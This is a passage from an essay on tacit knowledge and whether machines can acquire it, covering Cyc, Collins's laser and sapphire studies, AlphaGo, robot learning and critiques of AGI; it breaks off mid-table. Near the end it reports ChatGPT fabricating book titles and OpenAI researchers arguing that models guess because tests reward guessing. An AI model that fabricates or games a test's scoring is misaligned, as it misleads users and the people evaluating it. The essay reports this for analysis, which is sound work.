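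Lenat (1995) estimated in *CYC* that a person-century of work had by then produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms, the basic statements from which the rest follow. After forty years, the project had tens of millions of axioms.

Cyc did find paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find candidates for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to explain its reasoning for each patient it chose. The developers first had to add new medical knowledge, so Cyc's common-sense knowledge alone was not enough. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA also asked for Cyc's help with preventing terrorism,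 and the bank Goldman Sachs asked for help with detecting insider trading.

None of this was the general intelligence that Lenat had been aiming for. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the essayist Yuxi Liu's verdict that the project "has failed". But *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though Wolfram admits that he never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks, credits Lenat with being the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that its techniques for large-scale reasoning and for representing context have since affected most people's lives. Near the end of his life, Lenat argued for building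 an engine like Cyc into language models.

Cyc is hard to interpret as evidence about tacit knowledge. It remained unfinished after forty years of work, which suggests that writing out common sense by hand is impractical. But the reason could be that some of it is impossible to state, that there is too much of it, or that logic is a bad notation for it, and Cyc's history is not enough to tell which. Most of what the staff typed in had gone unwritten because it was too obvious to need saying, such as the fact that a mouse is not a moose. Cyc's history also has no bearing on what a program might learn from data.

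### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Knowledge can also go unwritten when other people badly need it. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure an electric discharge through the gas usually collapses into a spark, and the laboratory prevented this by using a pulse too short for a spark to form. The device was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days.

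Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later visited five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although these were plentiful and several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. The informant also had to have built a laser. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but no laser.

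Even after a visit, attempts to build a laser often failed and led to more visits and telephone calls. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when they could not find out why it did nothing.

Part of the trouble was secrecy. Competing scientists would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything, and one said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the successful builders also did not know which features of their own machines mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

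The best-known detail comes from a 2010 article by Collins, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of his later theory. One wire, the top lead, had to be short. A longer wire has more inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more strongly, and this laser depends on a very sudden pulse. A circuit diagram shows which parts a wire connects but usually not how long it is, so a builder working from the diagram had no reason to keep the lead short. People who copied a working laser got a short lead without knowing that it mattered.

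The critique objects that this is a strange example of tacit knowledge, because if nobody knew that the lead had to be short, there was no tacit knowledge of it. This seems right, and it also makes the case less useful as an argument against machines, since a machine that copied the layout would have got the short lead too.

In 1974 Collins concluded from his laser study that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle", but the study does not support so strong a claim. "Keep the top lead short" works as an instruction once somebody has noticed the need for it. By the time he wrote, one journal had published plans with scale drawings and part numbers, and two Canadian firms had bought rights to make versions of the laser.

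In a later case, the skill was harder to pass on. For about twenty years, a team in Moscow had reported sapphire crystals with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly a vibration dies away) of up to 400 million, while no Western laboratory could get above about 50 million. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group in Glasgow who spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then hosted a Russian colleague for a week, and still failed. They passed 100 million in June 1999, after another week with him. Much of the skill was in hanging the crystal from a thread so that it lost almost no energy. Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that such visits can pass on, from deliberate secrets to abilities that people may never be able to explain. He noted that scientists can put much of this knowledge into words as they understand an experiment better.

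### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

By 2010, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins had reduced the five kinds to three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do without the person being able to describe how. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in it.

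In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins calls the relational kind "tacit for no deep reason". Its owner may be keeping it secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins had come to place much of the TEA-laser knowledge in this category. A programmer can put relational knowledge into a machine once somebody has stated it, although stating it may take a long time. According to the business blog Commoncog, researchers who study how experts make decisions often need weeks or months to describe what one kind of expertise consists of.

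Collins does not see somatic knowledge as much of an obstacle for machines either. A robot with quick enough reactions could use the formula to balance on Polanyi's bicycle. Skilled typists slow down if they pay attention to the keys, but a typing machine would not, so he attributes the slowing to human bodies rather than to typing. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this confuses a person's knowledge with the task, since a typist's own knowledge does not become less tacit when somebody elsewhere builds a typing machine. The objection is fair as a point about knowledge, but Collins's view is more useful for judging whether a machine can do the work, because that depends on the task.

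He draws the line at collective knowledge. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in a particular society will accept. He says collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", a qualification that summaries of his view often omit. He means that small steps from present science will not make it explicit, though some genius might explain social life tomorrow. He did not try to prove that no machine could ever have collective knowledge.

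### Salutes and greetings

This line rests on a distinction that Collins worked out with the philosopher Martin Kusch in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). A soldier who salutes properly makes the same movement each time, so a machine could get the salute right by reproducing that movement. Collins and Kusch call such actions mimeomorphic, from a root meaning "copy". They call actions such as greeting people polimorphic, a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city", because their form varies and society determines which form is right. A handshake is fine when two colleagues meet in the morning but peculiar when they pass in the corridor for the fifth time that day, when a nod or nothing at all is better.

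*Ways of Going On* applies the distinction to medical practice. According to its abstract, some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated for any machine, but it would be a mistake to confuse these with actions that people can master only through socialisation.

Most activities mix the two. In a 2011 post on his blog DevelopSense, the software tester Michael Bolton uses driving as an example: changing gear is mimeomorphic, but merging into traffic is not. He repeats Collins's observation that British and American drivers expect others to obey the rules and get furious when they don't, whereas drivers in China and India expect the unexpected. Bolton adds that people there stay calm about it, but a Chinese driver commented that he was "upset all the time". This correction somewhat supports Collins, since it took a member of the society to see the outsiders' mistake.

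The argument for socialisation is that a machine that copies behaviour will fail at polimorphic actions, because the right behaviour next time may be one it has never seen. People succeed because they understand the situation as their society does, and they get this understanding by taking part in that society. So a machine must take part too if it is to match them.

The first step is weaker than it looks. It shows only that no fixed movement will do, but a program could vary its output according to who is in the corridor and how often they have met that day. Collins has to show that no program could learn how the right response depends on the situation without joining in. His main evidence is that people learn it by joining in, but how people learn something is weak evidence about how a machine could learn it.

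### Would a machine have to join in?

Collins restated his case for neural networks in *Artifictional Intelligence*, published just before large language models became widely used. In an interview about the book with BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, he said that engineers were trying to copy the brain when human intelligence is located in society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes the brain is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Collins would add a top layer to that hierarchy, made up of the brains of everyone a person associates with. Nobody can recognise a cricket bat without getting the idea of one from a society that plays cricket. He also doubted that people could build a machine as sensitive to context as they are, because they cannot explain their own sensitivity to it. Dreyfus made the same inference, and face recognition is a counterexample to both versions.

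His tests were better than that argument. He had Google Translate put "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big" into French, and then changed "big" to "small". The word "it" then refers to the suitcase, which has a different gender from the trophy in French, but the translated pronoun still matched the trophy. Language models now handle such sentences easily, which counts against Collins's choice of test, though not necessarily against his theory.

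Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the book with some sympathy. He thought Collins was probably right that pattern recognition alone would not be enough to master language, and he valued a sociologist's outside view. But he found the book poorly connected to current AI research, with little on the alternatives to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and he was not convinced that a machine has to live among people. About a decade earlier, he had asked experts on AGI whether it would need a robot body, a body in a virtual world, or only a channel for text or speech. Most said text or speech would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right but thought the question was hard to settle, and that a poll of people who work on AGI certainly could not settle it.

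One of Baum's examples is a stronger objection to Collins than his survey is. Collins had found that Google Translate turned the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into nonsense when translating it into Chinese and back. When Baum tried it, he got "I am in short leg field". Baum is American and does not know what a short leg is, but he saw at once that the translation was wrong because "field" had changed from a verb to a noun. He could notice this because he knew English, without belonging to the cricketing world. But he had learned English among people, so the example does not show whether a machine could learn it from text.

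After years of talking to gravitational-wave physicists, Collins passed as one in a written test judged by real physicists. He also accepted that people born with severe physical disabilities can become completely fluent, so he thought that fluency doesn't require a normal human body and that Dreyfus had overemphasized the body. But if talking is enough to make a sociologist sound like a physicist, it is harder to say why a very large record of other people's talk could not do the same for a machine. Collins's answer is that a speaker takes part in a society, while a reader only observes it. His test result doesn't show whether taking part is necessary, because he had done both.

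The failures of expert systems do not help him much here. An interview can collect only what the expert manages to say, in the time available, to an engineer who may not know what to ask. Its failure shows a limit of interviews, and a program that learns from examples does not need one. Such programs existed before modern neural networks. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one obtained from a plant pathologist and one derived by a program from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72% of the time and the program's rules about 98%. But people still had to look at every plant and describe its leaves, stem and seeds to the computer in terms the researchers had chosen in advance.

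## 2012 to 2026: machines that learn skills nobody wrote down

In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a neural network, in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Unlike the soybean program, AlexNet worked directly from pixels. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet got all five wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up on 26.2%. People had labelled the training photographs with words such as "leopard", but nobody had programmed the network to look for spots or fur.

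### A taster who gives no reasons

A program can learn from an expert's verdicts alone. Suppose, for example, that a taster can tell good orange juice from bad but cannot say how. A laboratory measures the sugar and acid in two samples. The taster says the sample with 2 units of sugar and 1 of acid, written (2,1), is good and the other, (1,2), is bad.

A perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, can learn from these verdicts. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results:

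score = *w*₁ × sugar + *w*₂ × acid

The answer is "good" if the score is above zero and "bad" otherwise. Both weights start at zero. When an answer is wrong, the training procedure adds the juice's measurements to the weights if the juice is good and subtracts them if it is bad.

| Juice | Taster's verdict | Weights before | Score | Perceptron's answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | good | (0,0) | 0 | bad | (2,1) |
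| (1,2) | bad | (2,1) | 4 | good | (1,−1) |
| (2,1) | good | (1,−1) | 1 | good | (1,−1) |
| (1,2) | bad | (1,−1) | −1 | bad | (1,−1) |

Two corrections are enough to produce weights that amount to the rule "good if there is more sugar than acid", which the taster never stated and might not agree with.

The rule may also be wrong. Suppose the taster finds a third juice, (10,1), sickly and calls it bad. The perceptron gives it a score of 9, and more training will not help, because no pair of weights can sort all three juices. Eight portions of the sour juice and three of the sickly one contain the same sugar and acid as 19 portions of the good one:

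8 × (1,2) + 3 × (10,1) = 19 × (2,1)

The scores add up in the same way, so if neither bad juice scores above zero, the good one cannot either. The solution is to put a layer of intermediate quantities between the measurements and the score. For example:

*h*₁ = sugar − acid, or 0 if that is negative
*h*₂ = sugar − 5, or 0 if that is negative
score = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

The good juice now scores 1, the sour one 0 and the sickly one −1, so all three answers are right. The second quantity measures something like "too sweet". I made up these numbers to fit the example, but in a real network the training procedure sets them.

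### Billions of weights

In a network with many layers, any of the weights might be responsible for a mistake. The training procedure therefore works backwards from the answer, calculating how much the error *E* would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. The principle is the same for three weights or a hundred billion. A large network can start from raw pixels or sound, so nobody has to decide in advance that sugar and acid are what matter, but we can't read off its finished rule as we could with (1,−1). If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, training a perceptron is guaranteed to find one after a finite number of corrections. Large networks have no such general guarantee. Many different settings of their weights may also fit the same examples but disagree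 about new ones, which is how a network can end up detecting snow instead of wolves.

People sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem as proof that a neural network can learn anything. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a more general one in the same year. It concerns networks with one intermediate layer of *N* units, which compute

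*F*(*x*) = *v*₁σ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *v*ₙσ(*w*ₙ·*x* + *b*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

where *x* is the list of inputs, σ is a fixed S-shaped curve and the other letters are weights. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε above zero. The theorem says that for some *N* and some weights, *F*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) by less than ε throughout that range.

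This is a weaker result than it sounds:

- *N* may be too large for any real computer.
- Suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.
- A limited number of examples may not reveal which function is the right one.
- Outside the range, the network's answers may be nonsense. One that agrees with the taster up to 10 units of sugar could be wrong about 20.

Ordinary polynomials have the same property, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so the property is not evidence that a system can think. The theorem about neural networks does rule out the objection that they are the wrong kind of formula to represent a skill such as the taster's. Whether training can produce the skill has to be tested by experiment.

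### Autor and Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 the MIT economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the fact that people know more than they can tell, and argued that it explained which jobs computers had taken over. Bookkeeping and repetitive factory work follow steps that a programmer can write down, so computers had replaced many of the people who did them. Employment had grown in jobs as different as cleaning hotel rooms and persuading clients, which require judgement that nobody knows how to write down.

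Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers could simplify a machine's surroundings until it no longer needed the tacit skill, as warehouse owners did when they laid out their buildings to suit robots. Or they could use machine learning to infer the skill from examples. He thought machine learning was promising but that its results so far were erratic, sometimes uncannily good and often mediocre. Ten years later he had changed his mind about what computers could do, and wrote in a 2024 essay that AI was good at the non-routine tasks earlier software could not do, but less dependable at the exact procedures earlier software had always handled well.

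### Go

The best-known demonstration came between these two judgements, in the game of Go. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, far more than in chess, so Deep Blue's method would not work. Expert players often relied on intuition, and Fjelland notes that they could describe some positions only as having "good shape".

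DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo in stages. Its engineers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the kinds of moves that had led to wins. A second network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search program used the first network to pick moves worth considering and the second to evaluate the positions they led to.

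In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, and its network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing itself. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so it had to be much better at choosing which ones to examine. Dreyfus had said that people could pick out the essential features of a position in a way that no digital computer could imitate. AlphaZero achieved the same result on a digital computer, though not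 necessarily in the way people do.

If we judge by performance, a program can learn a largely tacit skill from examples or practice. But AlphaZero had advantages that a trainee nurse or manager lacks. The rules were exact, every game had a clear result, and it could play 44 million games of chess in which its mistakes harmed no one.

AlphaZero's methods also left surprising gaps. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free program that had learned Go much as AlphaZero had. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even with KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though the opponent was a poor player by normal standards. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo did not respond to until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14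 games out of 15. So a program may be far better than any human in ordinary games and still lack something an amateur understands.

### Fjelland: computers are not in the world

Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge, but only in an idealised world, which he thinks is fundamentally different from the one people live in. His main argument is about causes:

1. Human-like intelligence requires an understanding of causes.
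2. Correlations are not enough for this. To learn what causes what, we must intervene by changing something and seeing what happens.
3. Computers cannot intervene, because they are not in the world.
4. Therefore computers cannot have human-like intelligence.

The first premise is reasonable. Fjelland supports the second with Google's attempt to track flu through searches. In 2013 Google's model estimated twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official American figures showed. It had probably relied partly on searches that become more common every winter, whether or not many people have flu.

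The example shows that correlations can mislead, but not that intervention is the only remedy. Fjelland himself mentions two cases in which people learned about causes without intervening. Researchers gathered evidence that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with nonsmokers. In the London cholera epidemic of the 1850s, the doctor John Snow compared customers of two water companies, without having decided who drank which water. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of the company that drew from a polluted stretch of the Thames, and 37 among customers of its rival. Snow later closed a pump, but the comparison was already strong evidence. People can also learn about causes from others, which is how most people today know that dirty water spreads cholera.

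Taken literally, the third premise is false. A program carries out an experiment when it shows visitors one of two versions of a web page at random and counts how many in each group buy something. But by "in the world" Fjelland also means having a body, growing up and belonging to a culture. He borrows an example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist treats patients who have nightmares or believe that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. They all get worse, whatever he does. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald and his patients are prisoners in the concentration camp.

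Nobody could understand these patients without that fact. But readers learn it from a sentence, and most know about Buchenwald only from books and films. The example shows that context matters, but not that understanding it requires a body.

Fjelland also tried Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered sensibly but called the question dumb, and could not explain why. As Fjelland notes, any child could have explained it. But Mitsuku relied largely on patterns its developer had written, so its failure is weak evidence about programs that learn.

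### Robots that learn by demonstration and practice

Engineers can test the part of Fjelland's requirement that concerns bodies. Collins's examples of somatic tacit knowledge, balancing a bicycle and typing, were tasks that an engineer could program by hand. Folding a crumpled shirt is harder, because cloth can take so many shapes that nobody has written adequate rules for it. Robots now usually learn such tasks in three steps:

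1. A person guides the robot's arms by remote control. Many times a second, a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands.
2. Engineers train a network to predict the commands from the images, the joint positions and often a written instruction. The trained network is a control policy, a function that takes what the robot senses and gives its next movements.
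3. The robot practises. People or a program score its attempts, and a person may take over to correct a mistake. Further training makes the more successful actions likelier.

The person never has to explain how to hold the shirt, but simple imitation has two weaknesses. First, if some demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and others on the right, a network that minimises its average error may aim between the two paths and knock the cup over. Many newer policies therefore generate one complete short movement from the range of plausible ones. Second, small mistakes add up. A policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake at each step has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of completing 1,000 steps without one, and a mistake can leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered. Practice helps because the robot gets into these positions itself and learns how to recover.

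In 2025, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Science Robotics* that a robot succeeded almost every time after one to two and a half hours of practice per task, with a person correcting it along the way. The tasks included fitting parts into a computer and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower without knocking the tower down. The Jenga task is a good example of a bodily knack, and the robot learned it without anyone describing how to do it. However, each learned policy could do only the task it had practised.

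Working in unfamiliar places is a separate problem. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a robot running its model π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data. The robot could clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, and a much larger amount of other material, such as captioned images from the web. As the engineers added training homes, performance in a new home came close to that of a model trained in that home. The robot still could not manage some drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

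Outside testers got lower scores on more varied tasks. When a University of Pennsylvania group tested a related Physical Intelligence model in its own laboratory in 2025, the robot got about 42% of the way through a task on average, over some 300 trials. It sometimes stopped for no obvious reason and often misjudged heights. In a 2025 contest with 50 long household tasks in simulation, the winning entry scored 26%, even with partial credit. But in November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a later model had roughly halved its failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, by learning from its own attempts.

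These results are strong evidence against the view that bodily skill cannot be trained into a machine. They are weaker evidence that one robot could match a person at all the odd jobs in a house, since most of the 2025 successes were on tasks or in kinds of room that the training covered well. They also do not address the other part of Fjelland's requirement, belonging to a culture, because a robot can learn to fold laundry well without meeting it.

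### Landgrebe and Smith: minds are too complex to model

A different argument does not depend on bodies or culture at all. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that mathematics rules out AGI, and even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. In slightly shortened form, their argument is:

1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
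2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The publisher says that the core argument is the same in the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025).

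"Complex" has a technical meaning here. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Jonathan Simon, 2024) lists seven features attributed to complex systems. Among other things, such a system draws energy from outside, its parts and their functions change, and it is chaotic, meaning small differences in its starting state may lead to large ones later. To see why chaos limits prediction, suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. An error of one part in a thousand will be about a thousand times larger after ten days, and the forecast will be useless. Measuring ten times as accurately would gain only about three more days.

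The first premise is true by definition, and the fifth is plausible. The second is the easiest to doubt. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulating a person (doing something in the same way) from simulating one (getting the same results by any method). He argues that most AI researchers need only the results. People also vary a great deal, so a machine would only have to come within the human range. AlphaZero supports his argument, since it plays excellent chess without a model of any chess player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith say they have considered and rejected the alternatives to emulation, but their argument depends on whether they have also ruled out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

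The third premise confuses predicting a system with producing another of the same kind. A weather program cannot predict whether it will rain in Oslo a year from today, but it can keep producing realistic weather for as long as it runs. Simon makes a similar distinction about brains. A program might hold a conversation as well as a particular person does without being able to predict what that person will say next Tuesday. He adds that people cannot predict most complex systems either. They do not do as well as someone with accurate models of the world would, so they cope only in the sense of getting by without such models, and nobody has shown that a computer could not do that too.

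Rapaport's main objection is to the fourth premise. He separates an "epistemic cannot" (nobody currently knows how to model complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (no way to model them could exist). Landgrebe and Smith need the second, but in his view their evidence supports only the first. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would contradict known laws of physics. They also say that modelling complex systems would take a discovery greater than calculus, one that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought impossible. But Feynman and Heisenberg might have been wrong, and Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

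Simon is less fair when he says that they demand perfection, because the definition of an adequate model he quotes from them allows approximations whose errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. They claim that even a good enough model is impossible. That needs a separate argument for each purpose, because engineers use approximate models of complex systems all the time. Simon mentions the spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid 160 metres wide and seven million miles away, changing its course. He accepts that the orbits of a few bodies are much simpler than a brain, and NASA still cannot forecast the weather a month ahead.

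Landgrebe and Smith also made a claim that was easier to test. Rapaport quotes them as saying that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. He replied in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he did not think it understood what it was saying.

### Deutsch: possible, but not by training

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that AGI is certainly possible but that nobody knows how to make it. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he bases the first claim on the known laws of physics, which imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in as much detail as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does.

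If the physics is right, a program with enough time and memory could reproduce human skill, including skill that nobody can put into words. Penrose would reject this argument because he thinks the brain depends on physics that no computer can emulate, though most researchers disagree with him. The argument does not strictly contradict Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion. They accept that the brain obeys physical laws but deny that anyone could write the program, and engineers might never have enough time and memory to run it.

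Deutsch also gives tacit knowledge an important role. He calls ideas that are not in words "inexplicit", a term he discusses with the podcast host Lulie Tanett (2023) in *Physics of Inexplicit Ideas*. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, describes how people might have learned to light a fire before anyone could explain it. A learner watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy this usefully, the learner has to guess what each action is for, though the guess need not be verbal. If the kindling is damp, a learner who has guessed right will look for something drier, but one who only repeats the movements will fail. Deutsch concludes that even learning a tradition requires creativity, meaning the ability to come up with new explanations and criticise them.

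In *David Deutsch*, a 2023 interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch said that AI was improving in the opposite direction from AGI. Programmers improve a chess program by narrowing the range of moves it considers in pursuit of a fixed goal. In his view, an AGI would have to be able to question the goal, for instance by deciding to play something else. He said he would begin to take a chess program seriously if it asked to play tennis and nobody had told it about tennis. He therefore expects that, to build an AGI, programmers will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

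This part of his case is weaker than the argument from physics. Deutsch defines an AGI as something that chooses its own aims, but a system could match people at most intellectual tasks while working only on what it was asked to do. Evolution is also a difficult example for him, because he agrees that it produced human thought, and it did so without any theory of creativity, by keeping whatever helped genes to spread. This shows that blind selection can produce minds that invent their own goals, although selection for spreading genes is not the same as an engineer's training objective. In a later interview, Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch also said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, which would mean that he cannot prove that training will fail.

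Deutsch has said what would change his mind. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he spoke on 24 September 2025 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who suggested that a language model might solve quantum gravity within a few years. Quantum gravity is the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Altman asked about a future model that solved it and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Such a model would have come from the kind of training that he expected programmers to abandon.

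## 2023 to 2026: whether language models have tacit knowledge

AlphaGo learned a game with fixed rules, and household robots learn movements. Neither task requires knowing how the members of a society deal with one another, which is the kind of knowledge Collins thought machines could not acquire. Language models come closer to acquiring it because they learn from what people write. In the first stage of training, a model processes passages from books and the internet and learns to give a high probability to the word the writer used next.

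These models led Collins to revise his argument. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) accepts that neural networks come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. An expert system contained rules that an outsider had extracted from a group, whereas a language model learns the group's language from examples, much as a newcomer does. Collins now objects that a language model gets its examples from the wrong place and in the wrong order.

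### Groups within groups

Collins compares a society to a cauliflower, in which each floret consists of smaller florets. The largest group is the whole society, and nearly everyone in it knows the native language, the difference between truth and lies, and what counts as clean or dirty. It contains progressively smaller groups, such as scientists, physicists, and physicists who study gravitational waves. Most people belong to many groups, and Collins thinks most of what they know comes from those groups. To count as a group, people must share tacit knowledge that newcomers have to acquire. People with brown hair don't qualify, because someone hidden behind a screen could pass as one of them just by lying.

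People join these groups in three rough stages:

| Stage | Where it happens | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Family and local community | Spoken language, moral concepts |
| Secondary | School | Written language, first technical concepts |
| Tertiary | University, apprenticeship, specialist work | Specialist language and skills |

According to Collins, a language model starts most of the way through the second stage and has only the internet to learn from. It therefore misses the first stage, when he thinks children acquire the idea of truth. Parents consistently call a rattle a rattle. If they called it a dog one day and a mother the next, the child would never learn to name things and perhaps, he speculates, would never learn that there is a stable world to tell the truth about. Families and research teams work well because they restrict what newcomers hear, whereas the internet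 contains every opinion and its most active contributors may be cranks.

Collins adds a thought experiment to show that consciousness is not the issue. He thinks that a baby who could read at birth, but could learn only from the internet, would not form a stable picture of the world either. But nobody knows what such a baby would learn, so the example illustrates his view without supporting it.

The speculation about naming fits language models badly, because written English consistently calls dogs "dogs" and models learn such words easily. A mixture of opinions need not confuse a learner either. A model can better predict the next sentence on a page if it can tell whether the page comes from a physics journal or a flat-earth forum, so training rewards it for learning who says what. But the most likely continuation of a flat-earth page is more flat-earth theory, so this training does not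 reward the model for saying what is true. Companies therefore train their models further on human ratings. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with programmers as surrogate parents, and he worries that the owners of a few companies decide its content.

Collins's main evidence that something is missing is that ChatGPT fabricates. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in the title, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. A referee told him that a newer version no longer did this. Collins replied that a simple add-on could check book titles without fixing the general tendency to fabricate. If developers had found a deeper fix, he wanted to know how it worked, and he accepted that it might put his paper out of date.

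In a later paper, Collins and three colleagues list 13 weaknesses of language models. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they believe that people acquire a "classroom sensibility", which lets them judge when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they do not know. Models, in their view, have a "response imperative" and answer even without good grounds.

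A simpler explanation, which researchers at OpenAI argued for in 2025, is that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average, so it is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing scores −0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7), so admitting ignorance is better. Changing the scoring might therefore achieve some of what Collins thinks requires an upbringing.

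### A paper that physicists would not read

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, look for the missing knowledge at a late stage of socialisation, in specialist science. They return to a 2014 study in which Collins sent a paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper, by a professor of physics, argued that standard detectors, which send laser light along airless tubes, could not find the waves. One of the physicists praised its clear figures and well-explained equations, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins listed eight grounds for their decision. The second column below is an estimate of whether a machine could find the same information in writing.

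| Ground for ignoring the paper | Available in writing? |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | Partly, since publications show what the field takes for granted |
| Unstated features of its style | Partly, by comparison with accepted papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | Yes, from citation records |
| They had never heard of the author | Yes, from citation records |
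| They had never come across this article or others like it by the author | Yes, from citation records |
| The author had achieved little in science | Mostly |
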